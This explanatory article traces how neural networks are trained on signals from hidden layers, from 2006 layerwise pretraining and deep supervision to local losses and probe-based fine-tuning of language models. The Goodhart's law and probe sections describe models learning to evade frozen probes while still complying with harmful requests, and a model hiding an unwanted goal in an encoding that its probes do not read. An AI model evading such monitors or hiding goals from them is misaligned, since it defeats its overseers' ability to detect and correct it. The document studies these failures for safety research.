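# Training neural networks on signals from their intermediate layers, and when those signals stop tracking behaviour

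## How a signal from inside a network enters its training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through successive steps called layers. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs are good enough. The examples usually specify only the final output, and the training algorithm determines what the intermediate layers compute.

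Since 2006, researchers have also trained networks on signals from those middle layers. Some did this to make very deep networks trainable or to copy a large network into a smaller one. More recently, researchers have often used these signals to change how a language model behaves, hoping that good conduct is harder to fake in a model's internal workings than in its text. The difficulty is that training can improve a measurement taken from the middle of a network without changing the behaviour researchers care about.

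### Layers, loss and backpropagation

A network of n layers computes f(x) = f_n(…f_2(f_1(x))). Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer is the output layer, and every layer between it and the input is a hidden layer.

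The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example small enough to check by hand. There are three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1. The network should answer y when x is 1, and z when x is 0. Two hidden units are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h2 = ReLU(z − x)
output = sigmoid(10·h1 + 10·h2 − 5)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as the probability that the answer is 1. The unit h1 is active only when x and y are both 1, and h2 only when x is 0 and z is 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 0.993.

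Those weights were chosen by hand, but a real network starts from random weights and learns. A loss function compares the output with the correct answer and returns a number that is small when they agree. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all of these derivatives in one pass forward through the layers and one pass back. On the input (1, 1, 0), the backward pass starts from the error at the output, 0.993 − 1, or about −0.007. Multiplied by the weight of 10 that connects h1 to the output, this becomes about −0.07, and the weights going into h1 change in proportion. The weights going into h2 do not change, because the sum at h2 was −1 and the ReLU has a derivative of zero for negative inputs.

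The textbook's program learned this task from random weights in 10,000 passes through the data, and its answers came within 1% of the right ones on every input. But its hidden units took quite different values from those of the hand-built network above. On (1, 1, 0), they were 5.21 and 3.79 instead of 1 and 0. Correct outputs therefore don't determine what the hidden layer contains. This makes it possible to train a hidden layer towards a further goal without ruining the output, but it also causes most of the problems with such training.

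### The general objective

Most methods that put a loss on hidden layers are cases of one formula:

L = L_output + Σ_l λ_l L_l

Here L is the total loss that training minimizes, and L_output is the usual loss on the final output. The index l runs over the chosen hidden layers. L_l is an auxiliary loss computed from the activations of layer l, often with a small extra classifier, and λ_l sets the weight of that loss. If every λ_l is zero, the result is ordinary training.

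*A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains which weights each loss term trains in deep supervision, where hidden layers must predict the task's own labels. If the extra loss is at layer K, the layers after K learn only from the output loss, because they cannot affect the activations at K. Layer K and the layers before it learn from the sum of the two gradients. If the gradients agree, the early layers get a stronger signal than they would from the distant output alone. If they conflict, λ determines how much increase in the output loss is accepted for a given decrease in the extra loss.

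### Four routes for an internal signal

The formula requires a differentiable loss, but an internal signal can also affect training without one. The small network is enough to show the full range of ways a signal can enter training.

The first method is differentiation. Suppose someone wants the network to rely less on z and adds the penalty λ·h2 to the loss. On the input (0, 0, 1), h2 equals 1, and backpropagation shows that lowering the weight from z to h2 will lower the penalty. Each step therefore specifies exactly which weights to change, in which direction, and by how much. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, applied this method to the language model Gemma-3-1B. They averaged the activations at layer 20, used a small classifier to convert the average into a probability of toxicity, and added λ times that probability to the usual language-modelling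 loss.

However, halving the weights going into h2 and doubling the weight coming out of it, from 10 to 20, halves the penalty on every input without changing the output. No one has to plan this, because the penalty shrinks the incoming weights and the output loss then raises the outgoing weight to restore the right answers.

A target for the activations constrains a layer more than a score does, because it specifies what the layer should contain. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, trained the middle layer of a small "student" network to reproduce a hidden layer of a larger "teacher". Their loss is ½‖u − r(v)‖², where u is the teacher's list of activations, v is the student's, and r is an extra learned layer that converts the student's list to the teacher's size. If the hand-built network teaches the learned one without this conversion, then on the input (1, 1, 0) the teacher's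 hidden activations are (1, 0) and the student's are (5.21, 3.79). The loss is about 16, although both networks answer correctly with more than 99% confidence. Such training acts almost entirely on how the student gets its answer.

In reinforcement learning, the reading can enter training as a number in the reward. The network samples an output, the output receives a reward, and a policy-gradient update makes that output more likely in proportion to the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the adjusted reward as r − λs, where r is the original reward and s is a score for an unwanted concept, read from the activations. The reading can also reward a wanted property. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses internal readings this way to reduce a language model's hallucinations. Training does not differentiate through the reading, so the update contains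 no information about which weights produced the reading.

The penalty therefore has an effect on average only if the sampled answer changes the reading. When the small network samples a single answer, h2 has already been computed, so the penalty is the same for either answer and has no effect on average. In a language model, the sampled choice does change later readings, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input. The small network can imitate this by running twice, with its first answer used as y on the second pass. When x is 1, the second h1 is 1 after an answer of 1 and 0 after an answer of 0, so a penalty on the second h1 makes 1 a less likely first answer.

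Finally, the reading can be used to choose the training data. If we keep only the inputs on which h2 is zero, we drop two of the eight possible inputs, the ones with x at 0 and z at 1. On the remaining six, the right answer is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, so a new network can learn them without using z. The loss function is unchanged, but the data now describe a different task. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of filtering for preference data, the pairs of better and worse responses used to tune language models. Wehner and Fritz used their classifier to make such pairs. From five responses to each prompt, they labelled the one with the lowest toxicity reading as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, sampled eight attempts at each problem and trained on the four that scored best.

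A filter or a reward gives the training process far less information about how to satisfy the reading than a derivative does. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* leaves open whether this makes them correspondingly safer, and lists how much harder a reading is to defeat without gradients among its author's uncertainties. The essay also counts altering activations during training, for instance by adding a fixed vector to them, as training on internals. This changes what the network computes during training but does not grade it.

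### Probes and how to score them

The "small classifier" in several of these methods is a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define a probe as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at a layer, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no property, this reduces to a single score, w·h + b, whose sign gives the answer. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked the probe's gradient so that training the probe could not change the network.

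A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information from a layer, which is different from whether the layer contains that information. In the small network, the inputs x, y and z completely determine the answer, but a linear probe on them fails because no weighted sum of them separates the cases where the answer is 1 from those where it is 0. A linear probe on the hidden layer succeeds because h1 + h2 equals the answer.

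If the gradient can flow from the probe into the network, the probe becomes an auxiliary loss. The LessWrong post *in highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* grants that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an extra output. The probe's weights can be frozen or updated while the model trains. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that are trained for a few more steps after each model update. The difference could matter in the escape described above, where the rescaling halves a frozen probe's reading of h2, but an updated probe can double its weight to restore the original reading.

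To check the result, Wehner and Fritz held out probes that they had trained on separate data and never used in training the model. They also trained new probes from scratch on the finished model. If a new probe works and the old ones do not, the model still encodes the property, but in a form the old probes cannot detect.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If two toxic responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.75, even though a penalty based on the scores would fall by half. A high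 AUROC after training therefore means that the probe still tells the two kinds of response apart, but finding out whether the model produces fewer bad responses requires measuring its outputs separately.

### Three meanings of "tracks behaviour"

People who say that an internal reading tracks a behaviour may mean that it predicts the behaviour, that changing it changes the behaviour because it lies on the causal path, or that it will still predict the behaviour after training optimises the reading. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

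Yeung and Ramaswamy tested all three on a single probe. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The probe, applied at the end of the model's reasoning, predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

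To test causation, they added the probe's direction to the activations in the middle of a solution and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction. The difference in accuracy ranged from −7 to +2 percentage points, depending on how strongly they added the direction, which they interpreted as no effect. But the test used only 97 partial solutions, so the standard error of the comparison is about seven points, and the result can rule out a large causal role but not a modest one.

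The probe's predictions were almost perfect until its score became the reward. Training on that reward lowered accuracy on the task by 25 points, as the model adopted stylistic features that had correlated with correct answers in the data used to fit the probe.

A reading can change without any change in behaviour, even when it comes from a unit that causes that behaviour. If the small network had a third hidden unit, h3, with the same incoming weights as h1 and an outgoing weight of zero, h3 would predict whatever h1 predicts but have no effect on the output. A penalty could therefore drive h3 to zero without changing the output. Unlike h3, h2 does drive the answer, yet rescaling still halves its reading without changing the behaviour.

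### Goodhart's law

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, restate this for any optimiser that pursues a goal G through a measurable proxy M, and distinguish four ways the relation between M and G can fail.

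In the regressional form, M is G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If a probe rates a thousand responses for honesty, the top-rated response owes part of its score to activations that happen to raise it for reasons unrelated to honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, because in their simple model selecting harder for M still improves G, though by less than M rises.

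The extremal form arises when optimisation moves outside the range where anyone has checked the relation. A probe fitted to activations of ordinary size is not reliable on activations ten times as large, which training may well produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can come suddenly as a system scales up.

Causal failures occur when an intervention changes the measure without affecting the goal. Silencing the idle unit h3 is the simplest example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more familiar one. If longer answers tend to be better because having more to say increases both length and quality, a learned reward may favour length. Optimising that reward then produces answers that are longer but no better.

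The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals. A model with a goal that its trainers would remove might keep it in a layer or encoding that the probe does not read. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered this unlikely in its own experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, but warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Whether a network trained on a probe reward is a case of the cobra effect depends on whether one regards the network as an agent. The h2 example does not require treating it as one, and a probe's failure in training is not by itself evidence that the model is scheming.

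In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, with harm becoming more likely as the tail of the distribution of gaps gets longer. This is a reason to limit how much a probe can reward extreme activations. The loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this by falling to zero once every activation it grades is past the probe's boundary by a fixed margin. Despite this limit, models trained against frozen probes moved their activations across the boundary and went on complying with harmful requests, while training against continuously updated probes reduced the compliance.

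## The first auxiliary losses on hidden layers, 2006 to 2016

Researchers first gave hidden layers their own training signals because networks with many layers were hard to train. Before 2006, a network with several hidden layers usually did no better than one with one or two, and often did worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that little had been published about this because the results were negative.

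Auxiliary losses on hidden layers are usually explained as a remedy for the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation finds the derivative for an early weight by multiplying one factor for each layer between that weight and the output. In a chain with one sigmoid unit per layer, each factor is a weight times the slope of the sigmoid, and that slope never exceeds 0.25. If all the weights are 1, the gradient ten layers below the output is at most 0.25^10 of its size at the output, or about a millionth. The last layers then learn while the first ones stay close to their random starting values. If a loss is attached halfway up, its gradient passes through only five layers to reach the same depth, which raises the limit to about a thousandth.

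### Training one layer at a time

The method that revived interest in deep networks was originally developed to train belief nets, which model data as the product of hidden causes. The hard step in training them is inferring which hidden causes produced a given image. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) avoided this difficulty by training the layers one after another.

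Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which joins a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units and has no connections within either layer. Given an image v0, the machine samples hidden states h0, reconstructs an image v1 from them, and samples hidden states h1 from the reconstruction. In the simplest version of the learning rule, the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j changes in proportion to

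⟨v0_i h0_j⟩ − ⟨v1_i h1_j⟩

where the angle brackets stand for averages over examples. The update stops when the reconstructions show the same correlations as the data. The procedure then freezes these weights, passes every image through them, and trains a second machine on the resulting hidden states as if they were the data. After the last layer, a slower stage adjusts all the weights together.

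Hinton and colleagues showed that each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data, provided the layer starts from suitable weights. This guarantee applies to how well the network models images and doesn't extend to classification, but classification improved in practice too. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units misread 1.25% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.5% for the best networks trained by backpropagation without special knowledge of the task.

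### Supervised and unsupervised layers

The layers in this recipe could also be trained with labels, so Bengio and his co-authors tested which part of the recipe mattered, using networks with three hidden layers on the same digits. They pretrained some networks with Boltzmann machines and others with autoencoders, in which each layer learns a code from which a temporary decoder can reconstruct the layer's input. In a supervised version, they trained each new layer as the hidden layer of a small network that predicted the digit, then discarded that network's output layer and trained the next layer on top of the hidden one. Every network finished with ordinary training on the labels, so the pretraining affected only the starting point for that training.

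| Pretraining | Test error | Test error, top hidden layer of 20 units | Training error, top hidden layer of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Supervised, layer by layer | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| None, three hidden layers | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.59% |
| None, one hidden layer | 1.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

Supervised pretraining beat no pretraining, but was clearly worse than either unsupervised method and left the deep network no better than a shallow one. Bengio and colleagues suggested, but did not directly test, that the supervised procedure is "too greedy" because a layer trained to help a shallow classifier may discard information that only a deeper network could use. Suppose a label depends on whether two features of an image agree. Neither feature alone predicts the label, so a layer that can't yet compute the agreement gains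 nothing by keeping them, whereas a layer that must reconstruct the image has to keep both.

The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment. With wide layers, every network had fitted the training digits almost perfectly, which was odd if pretraining worked by making the weights easier to optimise. The researchers suspected that two wide layers at the top were making up for poor layers underneath, so they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units. The training error of the deep network without pretraining then rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the pretrained networks still made no training errors. The researchers took this as confirmation. But the unpretrained network's error on new digits fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%, so its trouble fitting the training set does not explain why it did worse than the pretrained networks on new digits.

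The paper also contains an early auxiliary loss in the modern sense. Unsupervised pretraining should help little when the structure of the inputs has little to do with the target. For such cases, the paper proposes training a layer on the sum of two updates, one for modelling its input and one for predicting the target through a temporary output layer. In a test that involved predicting the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 averages of past returns, the classification error was 43.0% without pretraining, 35.8% with unsupervised pretraining and 31.4% with the combined updates, which were used only on the first layer. On another dataset, where the task was to predict a number for each abalone, the three methods performed almost equally.

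Pretraining helped less when the network and the data were better suited to the task. A lecture slide, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, gives 2006 results by Ranzato and colleagues for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. With 600,000 extra distorted digits, the error was 0.49% using backpropagation alone and 0.39% with layerwise pretraining, a difference of ten digits on a test set of 10,000.

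### Targets for a middle layer: "Knowledge Matters"

Pretraining gave the hidden layers better initial weights but did not specify what they should compute. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) built a task that they thought would require such a specification. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, black and white, and contains three small shapes, similar to Tetris pieces, which may be rotated or doubled in size. To determine whether all three are the same shape, the network has to recognise each one regardless of its rotation and size, and then compare them.

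Their network had one part for each step. The lower part processed each of the 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels separately, using the same weights, and produced 11 numbers per patch. The upper part took all 704 numbers and produced the yes-or-no answer. In the version with "hints", the lower part learned to identify the shape in each patch, or that the patch was empty. The upper part then learned the comparison from the lower part's output. The version without hints had the same structure but learned only from the final answer.

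The 2016 journal version of *Knowledge Matters* gives test errors for three sizes of training set, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training images | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

After an extensive search over settings, a larger network without hints got down to 6.7% error on 80,000 images. Support vector machines, decision trees and ordinary fully connected networks stayed at or very near chance. So did versions of the two-part network with unsupervised pretraining, a method that had worked well on digits. The later figures weaken the 2013 claim that only the network with hints did better than chance.

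The comparison is uneven because hints add much more information. Each image has one yes-or-no label but 64 patch labels, so 80,000 images supply over five million extra labels. But more images did not easily make up for missing hints. A network trained without hints on more than a million freshly generated images still had an error of 27.5%.

Another experiment separated the value of the hints as a starting point from their value as permanent supervision. Gülçehre and Bengio trained on hints for a single pass through 40,000 images, which left the test error at 39%, and then continued with the final answer alone. By the 18th further pass, the error was zero. The hints had moved the weights to a place from which ordinary training could finish the job. In yet another variant they trained both parts at once on a weighted sum,

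L = λ L_hints + (1 − λ) L_task

with λ falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first 10,000 updates. This loss fell faster than the task loss alone, and the network trained without hints overfitted.

The network also standardised each of the middle layer's outputs before passing it to the second part, by subtracting the output's mean over a batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the network did no better than chance, even with hints.

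### Side classifiers on image networks

Patch labels like these are rarely available outside an artificial task. Deep supervision instead uses the labels the dataset already has. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014), Lee and colleagues attached a classifier to every hidden layer and added its weighted "companion loss" to the output loss. This is the general formula L = L_output + Σ λ_l L_l with every hidden layer included. The classifiers were support vector machines with a squared hinge loss, which is zero once the right class outscores the others by a fixed margin and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Wang, Lee and colleagues reported in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) that the method made training converge faster, but that the 2014 experiments used networks that were not very deep.

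GoogLeNet, Google's entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, was much deeper, with 22 layers. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) attached side classifiers at two intermediate points. As *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) observes, this is a special case of Lee's objective that keeps only two of the companion losses. Each side classifier was a small network with a convolution, a layer of 1,024 units and a prediction over the same 1,000 categories. Its loss had 0.3 times the weight of the main loss, and the team removed both side classifiers after training.

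"Going Deeper with Convolutions" (2014) gave three reasons for adding the side classifiers. They were expected to make the middle layers better at telling categories apart, strengthen the gradient reaching the early layers, and provide regularisation, keeping the network from fitting accidents of the training set. GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge, with the right category missing from its top five guesses on 6.67% of images. But that figure came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and the paper did not include a version trained without the side classifiers, so the win is not evidence that they had any of the three expected effects.

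To decide where to attach a side classifier, Wang and colleagues trained the network for 10 to 50 steps with only the output loss and measured the average gradient at each layer. They put the classifier after the layer where that average dropped below 10^−7, which was the fourth in a network with eight convolutional layers. In a network with 13, they got good results with classifiers after the fourth, seventh and tenth.

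The side loss started with a weight of 0.3, which was multiplied by (1 − t/N) after each pass t of N through the data, following Lee's method. With 65 passes, this rule as written reduces the weight to about 0.12 after ten passes and below 0.01 after twenty, so the network learned almost entirely from its output loss for most of the training.

The eight-layer network with a side classifier ranked the wrong category first for 33.8% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 34.7% for a network of the same structure without one. It also took about five days to train instead of six. However, the network without a side classifier started from the weights of a smaller trained network, and the six days included training that smaller network. The experiment therefore compares two remedies for weak gradients and can't isolate the effect of adding a side loss to an otherwise identical training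 run. The 13-layer network reached 31.8%, but there was no 13-layer network trained without side classifiers to compare it with.

Some of the weakness they measured also came from their starting weights, which they drew in every layer from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a ReLU layer where each unit has 2,304 inputs, a typical number for a convolution, these weights shrink the signal to about √(2304/2) × 0.01 = 0.34 of its size. Several such layers in a row make the signal very small, whatever the task.

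### What the side classifiers added

By 2015, people credited side classifiers with faster training, regularisation and higher final accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Faster training means reaching a given accuracy in fewer steps. Regularisation means a smaller gap between performance on the training data and on new data. Higher final accuracy means a better result on new data at the end of training, and it can come from either a better fit to the training data or a smaller gap. For example, on 80,000 images, the network without hints in "Knowledge Matters" made no training errors but 12.4% test errors, so its remaining problem was generalisation. The larger, tuned network made 5.3% training errors and 6.7% test errors, so most of its remaining problem was the fit.

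*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) compared successors of GoogLeNet with and without side classifiers. The networks learned at virtually the same pace until both were highly accurate. Near the end of training, the network with side classifiers pulled ahead and levelled off at a slightly higher accuracy. Removing the lower of its two side classifiers did not harm the final result. Szegedy and his colleagues concluded that their original idea, that side classifiers help early layers develop useful features, was "most likely misplaced". In control experiments on GoogLeNet itself, the total effect was around 0.5%, and a single side classifier was enough to obtain it.

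The 2015 paper proposed instead that side classifiers act as regularisers. Its evidence was that the main classifier improved when the side branch contained dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or batch normalisation, described below. In the final version of the network, known as Inception-v3, normalising the fully connected layer of the side branch as well as its convolutions lowered the error from 21.6% to 21.2%. This evidence is indirect, because a regulariser should narrow the gap between training error and test error, and the paper's argument is based on final accuracy. The finding about speed is firmer, because a stronger gradient to the early layers should have had a visible effect at the beginning of training, when the two curves coincided.

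That result is consistent with the faster convergence Lee and colleagues found. The Inception networks of 2015 already used batch normalisation, so their early layers no longer had the problem the side classifiers were meant to solve.

### Why the original need disappeared

Batch normalisation is close to the standardisation step in "Knowledge Matters", applied throughout a network. For each unit it computes

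x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values over the current batch. It then multiplies x̂ by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If all of a unit's incoming weights halve, σ halves as well and x̂ stays the same. Badly scaled weights in successive layers therefore no longer combine to shrink the signal. Szegedy and colleagues list GoogLeNet's error on its first guess as 29% without batch normalisation and 26.8% with it, at the same computing cost. This gain of 2.2 points is several times the effect of the side classifiers.

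Residual connections, which He and colleagues introduced at the end of 2015, directly address the product of small factors that shrinks the gradient. A residual block outputs x + F(x), so its layers compute a correction to their input. In a chain of single units, the derivative of such a block is 1 + F′(x). The product of ten of these derivatives expands to 1 plus terms containing F′, and the 1 carries the output gradient to the first layer without shrinking it, however small the F′ terms are. Networks with more than a hundred layers could then learn from the output loss alone. Most deep networks now combine residual connections with some form of normalisation, so the gains from side classifiers in 2014 and 2015 are a poor guide to what they would add today.

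The shape-matching task of "Knowledge Matters" was also less dependent on hints than it had seemed. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved it completely with a small fully connected network and no intermediate targets. They used batch normalisation, a different activation function, the Adam optimiser, and starting weights scaled to the size of each layer. On the 80,000 images of the original study, their network reached an error of 1% with 98.5% fewer weights than the larger network from 2016. They made all these changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one was decisive. Their reproduction of the original network also made progress without hints once they trained it for over 1,000 passes through the data.

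But the standard networks of 2018 could still fail on a task of the same kind. Ramapuram and Webb designed a harder puzzle, in which the network must determine whether all eight symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. ResNet-34, a residual network, averaged 79%, and no run of any conventional network passed 92% after 100 million examples. A human expert made one mistake in 100. Ramapuram and Webb then reached 100% by adding a layer that in effect counts the symbols of each type, again without labels for the individual symbols. This change of architecture served the same purpose as the hints had in 2013, though it too drew on the designers' understanding of the problem.

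### Later versions

*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple side classifiers directly to the hidden layers of very deep image networks may lower performance. The "too greedy" explanation from 2006 would predict this, since an early layer that must directly support a simple classifier has less freedom to produce features that later layers can use.

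Later methods therefore trained the hidden layers on different targets. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) generalises the approach of "Knowledge Matters" by arranging concepts in a hierarchy and assigning each one to a layer at a chosen depth. It requires labels for every concept. Another group of methods, which *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022) summarises, trains the side classifiers to reproduce the predictions of the network's deepest classifier, which are more informative than a single correct label. The 2022 method itself replaces class prediction at the hidden layers with a contrastive loss, which rewards a layer for giving similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and different activations to different images. An early layer then doesn't have to recognise the category without the later layers' processing.

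Early-exit networks also use side classifiers, but for a reason unrelated to weak gradients. They keep the classifiers after training so that they can classify easy inputs at a middle layer and skip the remaining layers.

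## Training each layer on its own objective, 2019 to 2026

GoogLeNet's side classifiers supplied extra gradients to a network that still learned from its final output. With a local objective, the hidden layers get no gradient from the final output at all. The designer cuts the network into blocks of one or more layers and gives each block its own loss. Block k computes

h_k = F_k(sg[h_{k−1}])

where h_{k−1} is the output of the block before it. The operation sg, for "stop gradient", passes the numbers forward unchanged but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. A small auxiliary network turns h_k into a prediction, and the loss on that prediction trains the auxiliary network and block k but nothing earlier. Only the last block learns from the real output.

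The most practical reason to train each layer on its own objective is to save memory. In ordinary training, the computer must store every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, and no layer can update before then. A block with its own loss can update as soon as it has processed a batch, and its activations can then be discarded. Separate machines can also train separate blocks, sending activations forward without sending gradients back. The other reason is that local losses may be closer to the way the brain learns. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) notes that the brain does not appear to send a global error signal back through its layers.

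### Local losses that came close to backpropagation

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2018) returned to the supervised layer-by-layer method that had done poorly as pretraining in 2006, this time with no end-to-end stage afterwards. An eight-layer network trained with linear auxiliary classifiers correctly classified 58.1% of ImageNet's validation images, slightly more than AlexNet (56.5%), which won the 2012 competition. Adding two convolutional layers to each auxiliary classifier raised the figure to 69.7%, but it also made the finished network deeper, because the last auxiliary classifier stays in it. The cleanest comparison with end-to-end training used VGG-11, a standard 11-layer network, and kept the final architecture the same. VGG-11 reached 67.6% when trained layer by layer and 67.9% when trained end to end.

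The auxiliary classifiers also affected what the layers learned. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, Belilovsky and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each layer of the finished networks. Accuracy rose faster over the first layers in networks built with linear auxiliary classifiers than in those built with deeper auxiliary classifiers, but it levelled off lower.

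Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, trained all the layers at once and gave each one two losses:

L = (1 − β) L_pred + β L_sim, with L_sim = ‖S(g(H)) − S(Y)‖²

L_pred is the usual loss of a linear classifier and trains the layer to identify each image's category. In L_sim, H holds the layer's activations for a batch of images, Y holds their labels, g is a small extra layer, and S is a table of correlations between every pair of images in the batch. With ten categories, the target correlation is 1 for two images of the same category and about −0.11 for two images of different categories. L_sim therefore trains the layer to represent images of the same category similarly.

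On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network had an error of 8.40% with L_pred alone, 7.16% with L_sim alone, 5.58% with both and 5.99% with end-to-end training. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings that Nøkland and Eidnes chose to suit the combined loss. Backpropagation generally reached a lower training error, so the local losses did better by overfitting less. That advantage should shrink on larger datasets, where overfitting matters less. The method worked better without residual connections. *Unlocking Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a 152-layer ResNet trained with it had an error of 48.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, against 39.2% with backpropagation. In the same comparison, SEDONA, which searches for the best places to cut the network and the best auxiliary networks, reached 35.9%, so cutting a network does not always make it worse.

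Löwe and colleagues' method, Greedy InfoMax, trains each block without labels. It divides an image into overlapping patches and, given one patch, trains the block to tell a patch from further down the same image from 16 random ones. If z is the block's output for the given patch and z′ its output for a candidate, the candidate's score is exp(z′ᵀWz), where W is a learned matrix. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true patch's share of the total score. To make this loss small, the block must preserve features that nearby patches have in common, such as the object they show.

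They tested the method on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled photographs and many more unlabelled ones. A linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-50 trained in three blocks got 81.9% right. The same kind of loss applied end to end gave 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, so the two were about equal. When the network was trained with labels instead, cutting it into blocks lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 65.2%. The contrast was weaker in recognising individual speech sounds, where cutting the network lowered accuracy by 2.4 points without labels and 4.3 points with them.

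### What early blocks throw away

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why local training with labels does worse than end-to-end training. They split ResNet-32 into equal blocks and gave each block a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the error was 7.37% with end-to-end training and rose to 10.30% with two blocks, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen.

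They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. In the early layers, it was far more accurate for the networks trained in blocks than for the end-to-end network, but it improved little in later blocks. To estimate how much information about the image a layer preserved, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations. To estimate how much it preserved about the label, they trained a new ResNet-32 on the activations and recorded its test accuracy. In the end-to-end network, the ResNet-32 was about equally accurate at every layer, while the reconstructions gradually got worse. In the networks trained in blocks, both measures fell sharply within the first few blocks. The early blocks had made the category easier for a linear classifier to identify, but had discarded information that a deeper classifier could have used.

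A probe can fail to recover information that is still present, but Wang and colleagues used the same procedure on both kinds of network. They found the same pattern on a dataset they built by placing handwritten digits on photographs. Local training usually left less information about the task's own label, whether the task was to name the digit, its position or the background.

A small numerical example illustrates the "too greedy" explanation that Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2006. The input has three bits. The first two, x1 and x2, are independent coin flips, and the label is x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The third bit, x3, equals the label 70% of the time. The first layer can pass on only two of the three bits, and it is trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier on those two.

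| Bits passed on | Local loss | Local accuracy | Best accuracy for later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.693 | 50% | 100% |
| x3 and one other | 0.611 | 70% | 70% |

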